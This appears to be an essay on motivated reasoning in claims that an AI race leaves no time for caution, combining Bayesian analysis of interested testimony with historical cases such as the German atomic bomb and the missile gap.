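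Kunda reviews earlier experiments by Kruglanski and his colleagues, which found that people under time pressure relied more on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. Their probability estimates also stayed closer to their starting number. If this carries over to boardrooms, a hurried board will put too much weight on the first estimate it hears. This error could favour either side, but the head who wants the early release usually speaks first, so it would tend to favour early release.

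A deadline can also draw attention away from what an action is worth. The mere urgency effect is the tendency to choose a task because it will soon expire, even though another task offers a larger reward. Zhu et al. (2018) acknowledge in *The Mere Urgency Effect* that people can have good reasons to do urgent tasks first, since important tasks are often harder and their rewards are often further away and less certain. The experiments were designed to test whether urgency attracts people even without those reasons.

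The marketing newsletter Why We Buy describes one experiment in *Mere Urgency Effect*. People chose between two otherwise identical tasks, one earning five chocolates and the other three. In one version, the five-chocolate task stayed open for 24 hours and the three-chocolate task for ten minutes. When the deadlines didn't differ, 13.3 per cent chose three chocolates, compared with 31 per cent when the smaller reward was about to expire, according to the Press Herald. The false urgency therefore changed the choice of about 18 people in every hundred, while more than two thirds still took the larger reward.

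The researchers found a similar effect with money. Government Executive (2018) describes people choosing a $20 gift card with a short deadline over a $25 card without one, although the task took three minutes and they had ten minutes to do it. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as busy. Zhu told Medical Xpress (2018) that people behave "as if pursuing an urgent task has an appeal all its own".

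Very short deadlines can make people less likely to take an offer. Delve's *Limited-time offers are limits on free will* reports an experiment by Mukherjee and colleagues in which people could collect free chocolate before a countdown ran out. Interest fell once the deadline became very short, and Mukherjee said people suspected "some kind of rip-off". LSE Business Review's *Shoppers under pressure shun time-limited offers* (2017) describes another experiment, in which lengthening an offer from 4 seconds to 12 made people 13 per cent more likely to choose it.

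These results are compatible with the mere urgency effect, since ten minutes is plenty for a three-minute task but four seconds is hardly enough to read an offer. People may also be more suspicious of a seller who sets a deadline than of an experimenter who assigns tasks. A board choosing between release dates differs from both cases and has far more at stake than the participants did. But if the effect does extend to such decisions, the board would spend its time on whether the rival is really six months behind and too little on what the review might catch.

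### Biases that favour hawks

Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon argued in *Why Hawks Win* (2007) that psychological biases make hawkish advice about war more persuasive than it deserves to be. Hawks, in their sense, favour coercion and doubt the value of concessions. Kahneman and Renshon listed the biases that psychologists had documented and found that all of them favoured hawks. For example, people tend to be overconfident about winning. They attribute an opponent's hostile behaviour to character and overlook the pressure the opponent is under. They also think less of a proposal once they learn that the other side made it.

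Their example of how people treat losses is especially relevant to closing-window arguments. Most people who must choose between losing $890 for certain and a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 take the gamble, though it loses $900 on average. For the same reason, a government that believes it is falling behind in AI might gamble on a crash programme, and a campaigner who thinks catastrophe is almost certain might back a drastic halt with only a small chance of working. Either gamble can still be right if the odds are good enough, and Kahneman and Renshon didn't claim that hawks are always wrong.

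Their argument draws on experiments with ordinary people and some historical examples, not on tests of how leaders decide. Their list of biases may also be incomplete, since people often judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a bias that would usually favour doves.

### Evidence about experts

None of the experiments in this section tested AI strategists. The participants were mostly students, members of the public and shoppers, and few had much at stake. Expertise might protect people who work on AI strategy, since they know the evidence better and often have to defend their forecasts to informed critics. But it might also make them better at constructing the justifications that Kunda describes. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says some researchers have shown that expert scientists are at least sometimes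 prone to motivated reasoning, even when thinking carefully.

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They tested a popular theory that people predict it will arrive shortly before their own deaths, in time for them to benefit. The predicted dates didn't cluster around the ends of the predictors' expected lives, which counts against this kind of wishful thinking. But wanting to live long enough to see AGI is different from wanting to race, keep research secret or stop the industry.

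A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Researchers could give people who work on AI policy the same evidence about a rival's progress and ask them how many months behind the rival was. Some would first read a proposal to race, others a proposal to pause, and a third group no proposal. Asking everyone beforehand which policy they preferred would show whether people estimate a smaller gap when they like the policy that a small gap is supposed to justify.

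## What an urgent claim tells the listener

The laboratory's board can't run an experiment on the laboratory's head, so it has to interpret the head's insistence that the rival is six months behind. People tend to confuse whether the window is closing with whether the head is reasoning from preference. The head's urgency is evidence on both questions, but much better evidence on the first.

### How far a warning should move the board

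Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 20 per cent is odds of 1 to 4. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose the board thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the window is closing, and an analyst with nothing at stake warns that it is. She would give this warning 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false, since even careful analysts make mistakes. The warning is eight times as likely if it is true, so the board's odds should rise from 1:4 to 8:4, or a probability of about 67 per cent.

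The laboratory head wants an early release anyway, and would give the warning 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false. The ratio is only 1.5, so the warning raises the board's probability that the window is closing to about 27 per cent. A third speaker, the sales director, stands to lose a bonus if the board believes the warning and changes its plans. She might keep quiet even if the window were closing, so she warns only 50 per cent of the time if the warning is true. But she would hardly ever invent the problem, so she warns 2 per cent of the time if it is false. The ratio is 25, so her warning alone should raise the board's probability to about 86 per cent.

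| Speaker | Warns if true | Warns if false | Likelihood ratio | Board's estimate after a warning | Board's estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested analyst | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% | 5% |
| Head who wants early release | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% | 6% |
| Sales director who would lose by it | 50% | 2% | 25 | 86% | 11% |

The head's wish for an early release makes the warning less informative, but the warning still slightly raises the probability that the claim is true. It could lower that probability only if the head gave the warning more often when the claim was false than when it was true, and wanting an early release doesn't make people do that.

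The head's silence would be more informative than the head's warning. If the head badly wants an early release and still doesn't claim that the rival is close, the board should lower its estimate of that probability to 6 per cent, almost as low as if the disinterested analyst had said nothing.

All these figures are invented. In practice the listener has to guess them, and the hardest to guess is how often the speaker would raise a false alarm, though a track record helps. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, describes someone who believes the world will end on 31 December, then learns that the prediction came from a charlatan who has made it every year. A warning from someone who gives it every year whatever the facts has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the board should stay at 20 per cent. But an honest forecaster who warns every year of a one-in-ten danger will also seem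 wrong in most years, so the listener needs to know how probable the forecaster said the danger was.

### Testimony against interest and costly signals

The sales director is the most persuasive of the three because the board thinks it knows her interests. If it has misread them, she loses most of that advantage. She may, for example, want an excuse to cancel a launch she expects to fail. If she would raise a false alarm 30 per cent of the time instead of 2, her warning should leave the board only 29 per cent confident that she is right, barely more than the head's warning would.

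Listeners can easily misread interests in this way when AI companies are involved. An executive's warning that the company's own product may be dangerous can serve the company's interests, even though it seems to go against them. The warning advertises how powerful the product is, and it may lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A listener who gives the executive the sales director's ratio of 25 assumes that neither effect matters.

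A speaker can also try to earn trust with a costly signal, which is an act that a sincere speaker would accept but an insincere or merely self-interested one would find too great a sacrifice. Suppose the head offers to give up the bonus that comes with an early release. If 60 per cent of heads who believed their own warning would make that offer, and only 10 per cent of those who didn't, the offer has a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of sincerity.

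Costly signals are good evidence against deception but much weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because motivated reasoners are sincere too. They may willingly give up a bonus because of a deadline that doesn't exist, and people have sold their houses because a prophet told them the world was about to end. Someone who has given up a lot for a belief may also become more reluctant to abandon it. For the signal to count, the speaker must also lose more than they gain. A researcher who resigns from an AI company in protest gives up a salary but may gain an audience and the admiration of people whose opinion matters more to them.

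### Why sounding urgent is weak evidence of bias

Suppose the board thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that motivated reasoning produced the head's estimate. A motivated head would sound urgent perhaps 95 per cent of the time, and a head with excellent evidence perhaps 90 per cent of the time. Hearing the urgency should therefore raise the board's probability of motivated reasoning from 30 per cent to 31.

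It would learn far more by discovering that the head has wanted an early release since the spring. Every head whose reasoning is motivated had a wish like this beforehand. If only a quarter of the other heads did, the likelihood ratio is 4, and the chance that this head's reasoning is motivated rises to 63 per cent.

The length of the deadline can also suit what the head wants. The head can justify skipping a two-month review only if the rival is close enough that the review would take up a dangerous share of the time left, but far enough behind that an early release would still make a difference. A gap of two years would leave plenty of time for the review, and a gap of two days would leave little lead to protect. An estimate of six months supports what the head already wanted. It may still be correct, but the board has a reason to ask how the head arrived at it.

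### Suspicious convergence

Gregory Lewis's *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* is the best-known account of this kind of fit. He wrote it for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In his example, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she cares mainly about human welfare, Oliver says that donating to the opera is also the best way to promote that.

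Lewis's reason for suspicion is statistical. If we scored 20 possible donations on how much they help the arts and how much they help welfare, and the two scores were unrelated, the best donation for the arts would have a 1 in 20 chance of also being the best for welfare. If the scores were perfectly correlated, the same donation would be best for both. Most pairs of goals fall in between. Knowing that the opera is excellent for the arts should then raise our estimate of how much it helps welfare, but it probably isn't the best option for both.

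Lewis thinks there are two reasons why the best on one measure is often not the best on a related one. First, people who push one quality to the limit often sacrifice another. Fast runners tend to throw further than slow ones, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. The second reason is chance. The fastest server in tennis is rarely the best player, because many others serve nearly as fast and one of them is likely to be better at everything else. Similarly, someone developing meat substitutes to spare animals should probably start with chicken, since a kilogram of it takes more animals' lives than a kilogram of beef, whereas someone trying to cut emissions should start with beef.

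The laboratory head wanted an early release because it would bring in revenue, and now says it is also the best way to keep the world safe from a reckless rival. The laboratory could respond in many other ways, such as improving its security or proposing that both companies keep their reviews, so it would be surprising if the most profitable response were also the safest. One of Lewis's readers proposed a similar example for his list: the claim that building enormous language models advances AI capabilities and is also the best thing for safety. Listeners should be equally suspicious when a campaigner who has opposed AI companies for years over copyright concludes that the halt they always wanted is also the best protection against extinction.

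Lewis also describes how someone making this error reasons. They accept an important new consideration, and their other beliefs hardly change. They find some way their old choice serves the new goal and point out that the alternatives are speculative, but they don't ask whether something else would serve the goal better. The head of the laboratory shows that an early release would help preserve the lead and never compares it with better security. Lewis admits that he once made such arguments for charities that fight global poverty, and he doubts that he based his decision to stay in medicine on its merits.

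### When convergence is innocent

Convergence is less surprising when there are few options. If the board can only release now or wait, and the scores for profit and safety follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, the more profitable choice will also be the safer one two times out of three. Convergence is also less surprising when the correlation is stronger, as when the best runner over 100 metres also wins over 200, or when the scores are spread unusually widely, because one option may then be so far ahead of the others that it wins by almost any standard.

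Modest claims need less explaining than ambitious ones. Lewis is suspicious of the claim that a vegan diet is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but not of the claim that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste. The head could make a similarly modest claim by telling the board that an early release is best for revenue and acceptable for safety. But the board could accept that and still keep the review.

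Several readers thought Lewis had been too suspicious. One pointed out that a class of options can easily include the best option by each of several standards, even if no single option is best by all of them. Lewis partly agreed, but replied that vegan diets are a small minority of possible diets, so it would still be odd if they kept coming out best. "Regulating AI" is a broad class that could well include both the best policy for jobs and the best policy for preventing catastrophe, whereas a particular halt on a particular date is a single option.

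Another reader argued that several advantages can have one cause. Animals use much of their food for moving and thinking instead of growing edible flesh, which is why meat tends to need more land and water than plants and to cause more emissions. It shouldn't be surprising that plants do better on all three. This is a good defence when it applies. Someone who thinks AI companies don't understand their own systems has one reason to expect both small accidents now and large ones later, so they can consistently support the same restrictions on both grounds.

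The then head of Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, raised the most practical objection. She was deeply unsure which cause was best, but because of her job, organisers kept asking her to argue for fighting poverty. A listener might have taken her for a biased advocate when she was only doing as the organisers asked. She also thought that people who always defend the same view could come to believe it more than they should. The same may be true of an AI company's policy director or a campaign spokesperson.

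Finally, the preference may have come from believing in the deadline. Someone who concluded ten years ago that AGI was near, and joined a laboratory or a safety group for that reason, will now have a job that fits the belief. Lewis suggests looking at which came first. If people who wanted a halt before they heard of short timelines accept those timelines more readily than people who heard of them before wanting a halt, that suggests bias. It isn't conclusive, because insiders' unusual beliefs may come from knowing more than outsiders do. One way to check is to see whether the insiders' earlier predictions were more accurate than other people's.

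### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the error of rejecting or accepting a claim because of its origin. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a president who dismisses a senator's argument as "politically motivated" and never answers it. The usual illustration is the chemist August Kekulé, who is said to have got the idea that benzene is a ring from a dream about a snake biting its tail. It would have been silly to reject his experiments because of the dream.

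McBrayer accepts the point about Kekulé but denies that reasoning from origins is always a fallacy. If an urn contains 90 white marbles and 10 black ones, knowing that a marble came from it is a good reason to think the marble is white. Similarly, knowing that a belief came from a source that is right nine times in ten is a good reason to think the belief is true.

He compares sources of belief to a fuel gauge that reads "full". If the gauge works, the reading supports the belief that the tank is full. If a wire is loose, the reading is worthless, and the driver should stop believing that the tank is full without concluding that it is empty. Philosophers call this undercutting a belief. If the factory installed the float upside down, the reading is a reason to believe that the tank is empty, which rebuts the belief. In the odds calculation, the three gauges have ratios above 1, equal to 1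 and below 1, respectively. A speaker with a strong motive is like the gauge with the loose wire. Critics who treat "the head profits from this" as a refutation are acting as if the float were upside down.

The philosopher Klement argues that reasoning from a belief's origins is far more likely to be sound when it supports the belief than when it discredits it. This may be because a single reliable source is enough to support a belief, whereas a critic trying to discredit it has to show that it has no other good support.

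It also matters whether the head is asking the board to trust the estimate or showing it the evidence. McBrayer holds that a cause can't undercut a belief if the evidence for the belief played no part in that causal story. If the wish for an early release merely prompted the head to measure the rival's progress, and the measurements are sound, the wish is as irrelevant as Kekulé's dream. But motivated reasoning often affects which evidence a person collects and presents. Lewis gives the example of a Christian apologist who argues for God's existence. Each of her arguments may look strong, but a listener should discount the overall impression because she has probably left out the best opposing arguments. The board should discount the six-month estimate too, until it has seen the other two.

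### When the belief is one's own

The laboratory head might accept all this and wonder whether to keep believing in the six-month gap. Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since G. A. Cohen described his own case in 2000. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those trained at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He suspected that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and this disturbed him. An AI researcher has the same problem if they expect AGI by 2028 but would probably expect it much later had a different laboratory made the first job offer.

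The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that people who learn their upbringing shaped a belief could simply count themselves lucky that it had led them to the truth. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that this would let someone ignore even proof that a hypnotist had given them the belief.

Roger White took a different view in his 2010 paper *You Just Believe That Because…*. As Vavova presents it, White thinks that learning what caused a belief is not in itself a reason to doubt it. Cohen should instead be troubled that intelligent, well-informed people disagree with him. White considers a version in which Harvard has no graduate students, though any it did have would reject the distinction. He grants that Cohen should still worry, but argues that the best explanations of this worry lead back to disagreement.

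Vavova argues that a belief can be open to doubt even when nobody disagrees with it. If a dictator had brainwashed the entire population, nobody would dissent, but anyone who found out would have good reason to doubt what they had been taught. In an experiment she imagines, a woman watches a video, reads some data about pet therapy and becomes convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell her that half the videos contained hidden messages that made people misread the data, and they won't tell her which kind she saw. She can't reasonably infer from how compelling the data seem that she saw a harmless video. The experimenters could in theory be victims of hidden messages too, but they have no evidence that they are, so they needn't worry in the same way.

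From this Vavova derives the principle that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief itself or on the arguments for it. She doesn't claim that the principle settles how large the revision should be. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, also argues that information about a belief's origin can by itself weaken the justification for it.

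Vavova seems to be right that the worry doesn't depend on disagreement. Her experiment also shows why it is unhelpful to say that everybody has motives. The remark applies to every belief, so it gives nobody a particular reason to revise one. The head has a more specific reason to worry, having wanted the early release since the spring and questioned only the two longer estimates. Rereading the shortest estimate won't help, just as the woman can't reassure herself by rereading the data. The head needs someone who doesn't care about the release date to look at all three estimates.

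### Who gets heard

Even disinterested testimony can mislead if it reaches the listener for reasons other than its accuracy. A prediction that everything will change within two years is usually more newsworthy than a prediction that little will happen. Suppose ten disinterested analysts study the rival independently, each with the same 10 per cent chance of a false alarm as before, and the board hears only that at least one of them has raised the alarm. This is practically certain to happen if the window is closing, but there is also a 65 per cent chance of it if the window isn't closing. The likelihood ratio is about 1.5, so the board should raise its estimate that the window is closing from 20 per cent to 28. The filtering has made a careful analyst's warning about as weak as the head's. The board could recover most of the lost information by finding out how many analysts looked and what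 the others concluded.

Recruitment is another filter, at safety organisations as well as laboratories. People who think AGI is a century away mostly work on something else and seldom publish forecasts. If an organisation only hires people who accept its premises, its staff will agree with those premises whether or not they are true, so their agreement isn't evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1).

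Warnings from several speakers also count for more when their evidence is separate. Two interested speakers like the head would then together raise the board's estimate from 20 to 36 per cent. If both have read the same forecast, the second may add nothing. Filters can hide alarms as well as amplify them. If a company's lawyers discourage staff from discussing safety problems in public, outsiders will hear few warnings however worried the staff are.

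Selection can affect actions too. Suppose ten laboratories independently judge whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that it is. There is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will release it, and that laboratory will probably be among the least worried. If instead any one of ten regulators could block a useful system, the most worried regulator would decide whether it was released.

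### The symmetry objection

People accused of inventing an emergency often answer that their opponents have motives too, so pointing out one side's motives proves nothing. An investor may lose money if the government halts AI development, and a professor who has said for 20 years that AGI is far away may not want to admit a mistake. Most people would also find it more comfortable to believe that nothing urgent is happening.

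Suppose a sceptic who profits from calm tells the board that there is no hurry. The sceptic would say so 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but also 60 per cent of the time if the window were closing. The sceptic's claim therefore lowers the odds that the window is closing by a third, which exactly cancels the head's warning and leaves the board's estimate at 20 per cent. Now suppose the board allows for the head's motives but treats the sceptic as disinterested, expecting a false reassurance only 20 per cent of the time if the window is closing. Its estimate falls to 8 per cent, even though it has learned nothing new about the rival, because it has examined only one side's motives.

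Speakers on both sides may have motives for their claims, but that doesn't make them equally unreliable or mean that a listener should ignore motives. One speaker may have a fortune at stake and the other only a little pride. Some motives are also easier to check than others. A company's accounts may record how many shares an executive owns, but no document records how much a campaigner enjoys being right. A listener who counts only easily documented motives will tend to find more bias among executives than among campaigners, whether or not executives are more biased.

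Lewis warns that accusations of bias are easy to return, tend to turn personal and are hard to settle. When Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, called short timelines a scam in 2019, her dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander was partly over what counts as lying. Lewis usually advises people to keep talking and answer the arguments, even when bias seems likely. If the head and the sceptic do cancel out, the board's estimate is back at 20 per cent, and the board can improve it only by finding out more about the rival.

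## Twentieth-century races and what the evidence later showed

The laboratory's board may never learn how far behind its rival was, but historians can sometimes compare what frightened people believed with what the other side was doing, once a war ends or a government opens its archives. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) describes two such cases for people who work on AI. In both accounts, brilliant people believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, helped their own country race ahead, and learned too late that the enemy had chosen not to race. Belfield relied mainly on two books. Declassified documents support the outline of the account but correct some details.

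### The German atomic bomb

German scientists were the first to split a heavy atom, and the refugee physicist Leo Szilard feared that Hitler would use the discovery to build a bomb before anyone else. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt to urge an American programme. Roosevelt approved the programme in October 1941, and serious funding followed. Spending on the Manhattan Project reached 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its peak year.

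American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. In June, the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that equally good scientists would know as much as he did and act on it.

He was roughly right about what they knew. But according to Belfield, Germany decided against a crash programme that same month. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the army needed the materials and workers for other weapons. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* dates the German conclusion less exactly, to the end of 1942. Research continued on a small scale.

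Compton's warning was reasonable to act on in 1942, given what a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have meant. He also wanted his own project to move faster, and nobody can now tell how much that affected his estimate. To his credit, he asked for better intelligence about Germany. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, didn't set up a dedicated intelligence group until late 1943.

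According to the Federation of American Scientists (1994), British scientists discovered in the summer of 1943 that Germany wouldn't get a bomb, but the Americans didn't accept what little the British said about it. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but he wouldn't treat the matter as settled while any evidence pointed the other way. Only the occupation of Germany could meet that standard. In June the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was already telling congressmen about the race in the past tense. In November, an American scientific team following the armies into Europe concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one.

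The physicist Joseph Rotblat then asked to leave Los Alamos, where the bomb was being built. According to Belfield, he was the only scientist to resign over this. He had doubted for some time that the Germans could win, but Underwood (2009) quotes him in *Joseph Rotblat* explaining that he stayed because he couldn't rule out a shortcut. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that others who had joined because of Germany stayed most often because they were curious to see whether the theory worked. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

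Japan was a real reason to continue, but it wasn't why these scientists had started. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying at dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Work on the bomb had continued past its original deadline, and people with different aims had found other reasons for it. Lewis warns about this kind of convergence, although an argument for the bomb that appeared late could still have been a good one.

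Secrecy made it harder for the scientists to reconsider. IEER's *Always the target* reports that officials had discussed Germany as a target as early as May 1943 and apparently rejected it, and that the scientists did not know. When Rotblat left, the head of intelligence at Los Alamos forbade him to tell anyone why. Belfield, quoting the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, says that officials threatened Rotblat with deportation. Rotblat himself describes being pressured differently, with a thick file that accused him of spying. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat stay silent.

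The Americans were wrong to think they were in a race with the Germans, and the Germans misjudged their own position as well. The physicist Bernstein and the historian Cassidy, who studied the German scientists' captivity in England, found that the prisoners thought they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range bombers. The fear was understandable, since the Soviet Union had displayed new bombers in public and American agencies could see little of its factories. According to Belfield, the Soviet air force had only 30 M-4 bombers in 1956, and Soviet factories made only 93 in total. The United States meanwhile built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers. Spy flights over the Soviet Union helped lower the estimates,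 but by then Americans had begun to worry about missiles.

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. It launched the Sputnik satellites that autumn. The United States didn't successfully test its own ICBM until November 1958. Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recalled 1958 forecasts that the Soviet Union would have several hundred ICBMs within two or three years. A Soviet lead of that size might have allowed a surprise attack that destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

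The internal CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975) compared the forecasts that the intelligence agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have.

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
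| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The joint forecast for mid-1961 was at least 35 times too high. Analysts had sensibly inferred from the Soviet Union's continued tests of its first ICBM that it would deploy the missile widely. But the missile was huge and hard to handle, and it couldn't stay fueled for long. Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

Some evidence cast doubt on the forecast before 1961. A panel of outside experts had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by mid-1959, but counted only 25 by August. The agencies concluded that there was no crash programme, but still forecast a large force. In early 1960 a CIA analyst, Roland Inlow, reported that nobody had found a launch site outside the test range. A committee then examined about 95 suspected locations, confirmed only the test range and classed four others as possible.

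How much a failed search should have changed anyone's mind depended on how likely it was to find a large missile force if one existed. If the chance of finding it was 80 per cent, finding nothing would lower a 50 per cent estimate that the force existed to about 17 per cent. If the chance was only 30 per cent, the estimate would fall to 41 per cent. The CIA and the Air Force were in effect arguing about this chance of detection. Inlow and a colleague used American experience to work out that a large deployment could need up to 500,000 construction workers, which would be hard to hide. The Air Force thought the search was missing the evidence, and spy planes had left large areas unphotographed.

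Satellite photographs, first taken in August 1960, and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, gradually settled whether the missile gap was real. Penkovsky called the gap a hoax, but warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles.

Belfield, following Ellsberg, says that an intelligence estimate of June 1961 found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. Declassified documents show that the estimates fell more gradually. According to Parkinson and Potter, the June estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gave a range of 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies cut this to between 10 and 25 in September, in an estimate published by the State Department as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The figure of four in the CIA history comes from later analysis of the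 whole Soviet programme. The American Prospect (1994) gives 185 American ICBMs for the autumn of 1961, compared with Ellsberg's 40. On any of these figures, the United States was ahead or at least not far behind, and by September the agencies no longer thought the Soviet force was large enough for a disarming attack.

Secrecy protected the forecasts from scrutiny mainly before September 1961. The Air Force guarded its list of suspected launch sites so closely that the committee checking the evidence had to demand it. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, had to defend a lower forecast to suspicious senators without discussing his most sensitive sources. Belfield thinks that classifying the June 1961 estimate above Top Secret kept the myth of a missile gap alive. But the September estimate stayed secret for only four days before the columnist Joseph Alsop published its main conclusion. In October,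 a senior defence official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American superiority.

The United States didn't slow its missile programme when the gap disappeared, and it eventually deployed over a thousand ICBMs. Belfield thinks the false alarm may have led it to deploy the missiles about five years earlier than it otherwise would have. This is hard to establish because President Eisenhower had already made the ICBM a top national priority in 1955.

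### Who was mistaken and who was lying

The clearest deceiver was the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, who boasted of mass-producing missiles he knew he didn't have. In June 1959, CIA analysts accepted this claim as fact. Their mistake seems to have been honest, since they lowered their estimates as better evidence arrived.

Motivated reasoning is a better explanation of the Air Force's estimates, though not a certain one. A large Soviet missile force would have strengthened its case for more bombers and missiles, and its forecasts were repeatedly the highest. In September 1961 it still estimated about 50 launchers, twice the top of the agreed range, and one of its four stated reasons was that Soviet foreign policy was aggressive. But a country pretending to be strong might also act aggressively. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, written for the president that month, General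 Cabell (1961) said the Soviet Union had been conducting its foreign policy with less strength than it implied. Still, the Air Force had put the force at 120 or more in June, so it did lower its estimate in response to the new evidence.

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, estimating "a few" launchers for mid-1961. But they competed with the Air Force for money, and a small Soviet missile force weakened the Air Force's case, so their accuracy doesn't show that they reasoned more carefully. Parkinson and Potter note that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

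John F. Kennedy, who campaigned for president in 1960 on the missile gap, is the hardest to judge. According to The American Prospect, satellite evidence quickly convinced him there wasn't one, but Belfield says it is still unclear whether he ever believed in it or just found it a useful attack on the Republicans. If he believed in it, he was repeating what generals and some official estimates had told him.

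Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks in his first summer at RAND, and he and a young colleague declined its generous pension because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. These sacrifices are good evidence that they believed in the danger, but the danger was illusory. Belfield says Ellsberg later suspected that manufacturers who profited from the build-up had helped supply the mistaken assessments. Ellsberg's memory for figures isn't always reliable. He told The Real News Network that the CIA's 1961 estimate was well over 100 Soviet ICBMs, which is higher than the declassified June range. He also said he had heard that the general in charge of American nuclear bombers believed in August 1961 that there were 1,000.

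### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1982 the Japanese government began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers, which would reason with stored knowledge instead of just calculating. Japanese companies had recently overtaken American ones in memory chips, so it was reasonable to take the project seriously. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that the United States could lose its lead in computing, and called for a national response. The Pentagon's research agency cited the Japanese challenge when it sought money for its own Strategic Computing programme, which eventually spent about a billion dollars.

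The Japanese project produced working machines but had little commercial success, and it ended in the early 1990s without transforming the computer industry. American agencies had already cut some of their AI spending by then, largely because their own projects had disappointed them. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold the kind of AI he was promoting, which is a reason to check his forecast, but many people without his interests were worried too. Secrecy played little part, since the Japanese researchers published their work and welcomed foreign visitors. The warning was wrong because it treated an ambitious plan as if it had already succeeded.

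### Threats that were real

Some threats arrived sooner than experts expected. American officials had often assumed that the Soviet Union would need a decade or more to build an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most probable date, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb the following month. Espionage had helped a great deal. In 1946, a correct warning that the American monopoly would end within four years would probably have sounded alarmist.

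The Soviet missile build-up was also real, but it came later than forecast. A later estimate in the State Department's historical series put the force at 205 to 235 launchers in mid-1964, so the Soviet Union reached the number forecast for 1961 about three years late. By then the United States had many more. A delay like this can defeat a closing-window argument even when the trend behind it is correct.

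The agencies may then have erred in the other direction. In March 1963 they saw no evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). By October 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,500 ICBM launchers, more than the United States. The estimate may have been right about Soviet intentions in 1963, before they changed, but anyone who relied on it for the next decade would have been badly wrong.

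Other countries really were racing at times. Britain and Germany competed to build battleships before the First World War, although British politicians exaggerated the German building rate in the panic of 1909. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953, nine months after the United States, though its design was less powerful.

### Objections to Belfield

One reader of Belfield's essay pointed out that both of his main cases supported his warning, while he mentioned the late estimate of the Soviet bomb only in passing and drew no lesson from it. Belfield agreed that the essay would be inadequate as evidence of a general pattern. He had meant it as a cautionary tale, to make people who feel they must join a race first check whether there is one.

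That is a fair defence of a story, but people tend to treat memorable stories as evidence of how often something happens. Someone who remembers only Ellsberg will expect the next alarm to be false, and someone who remembers only the Soviet test of 1949 will expect the same of the next reassurance.

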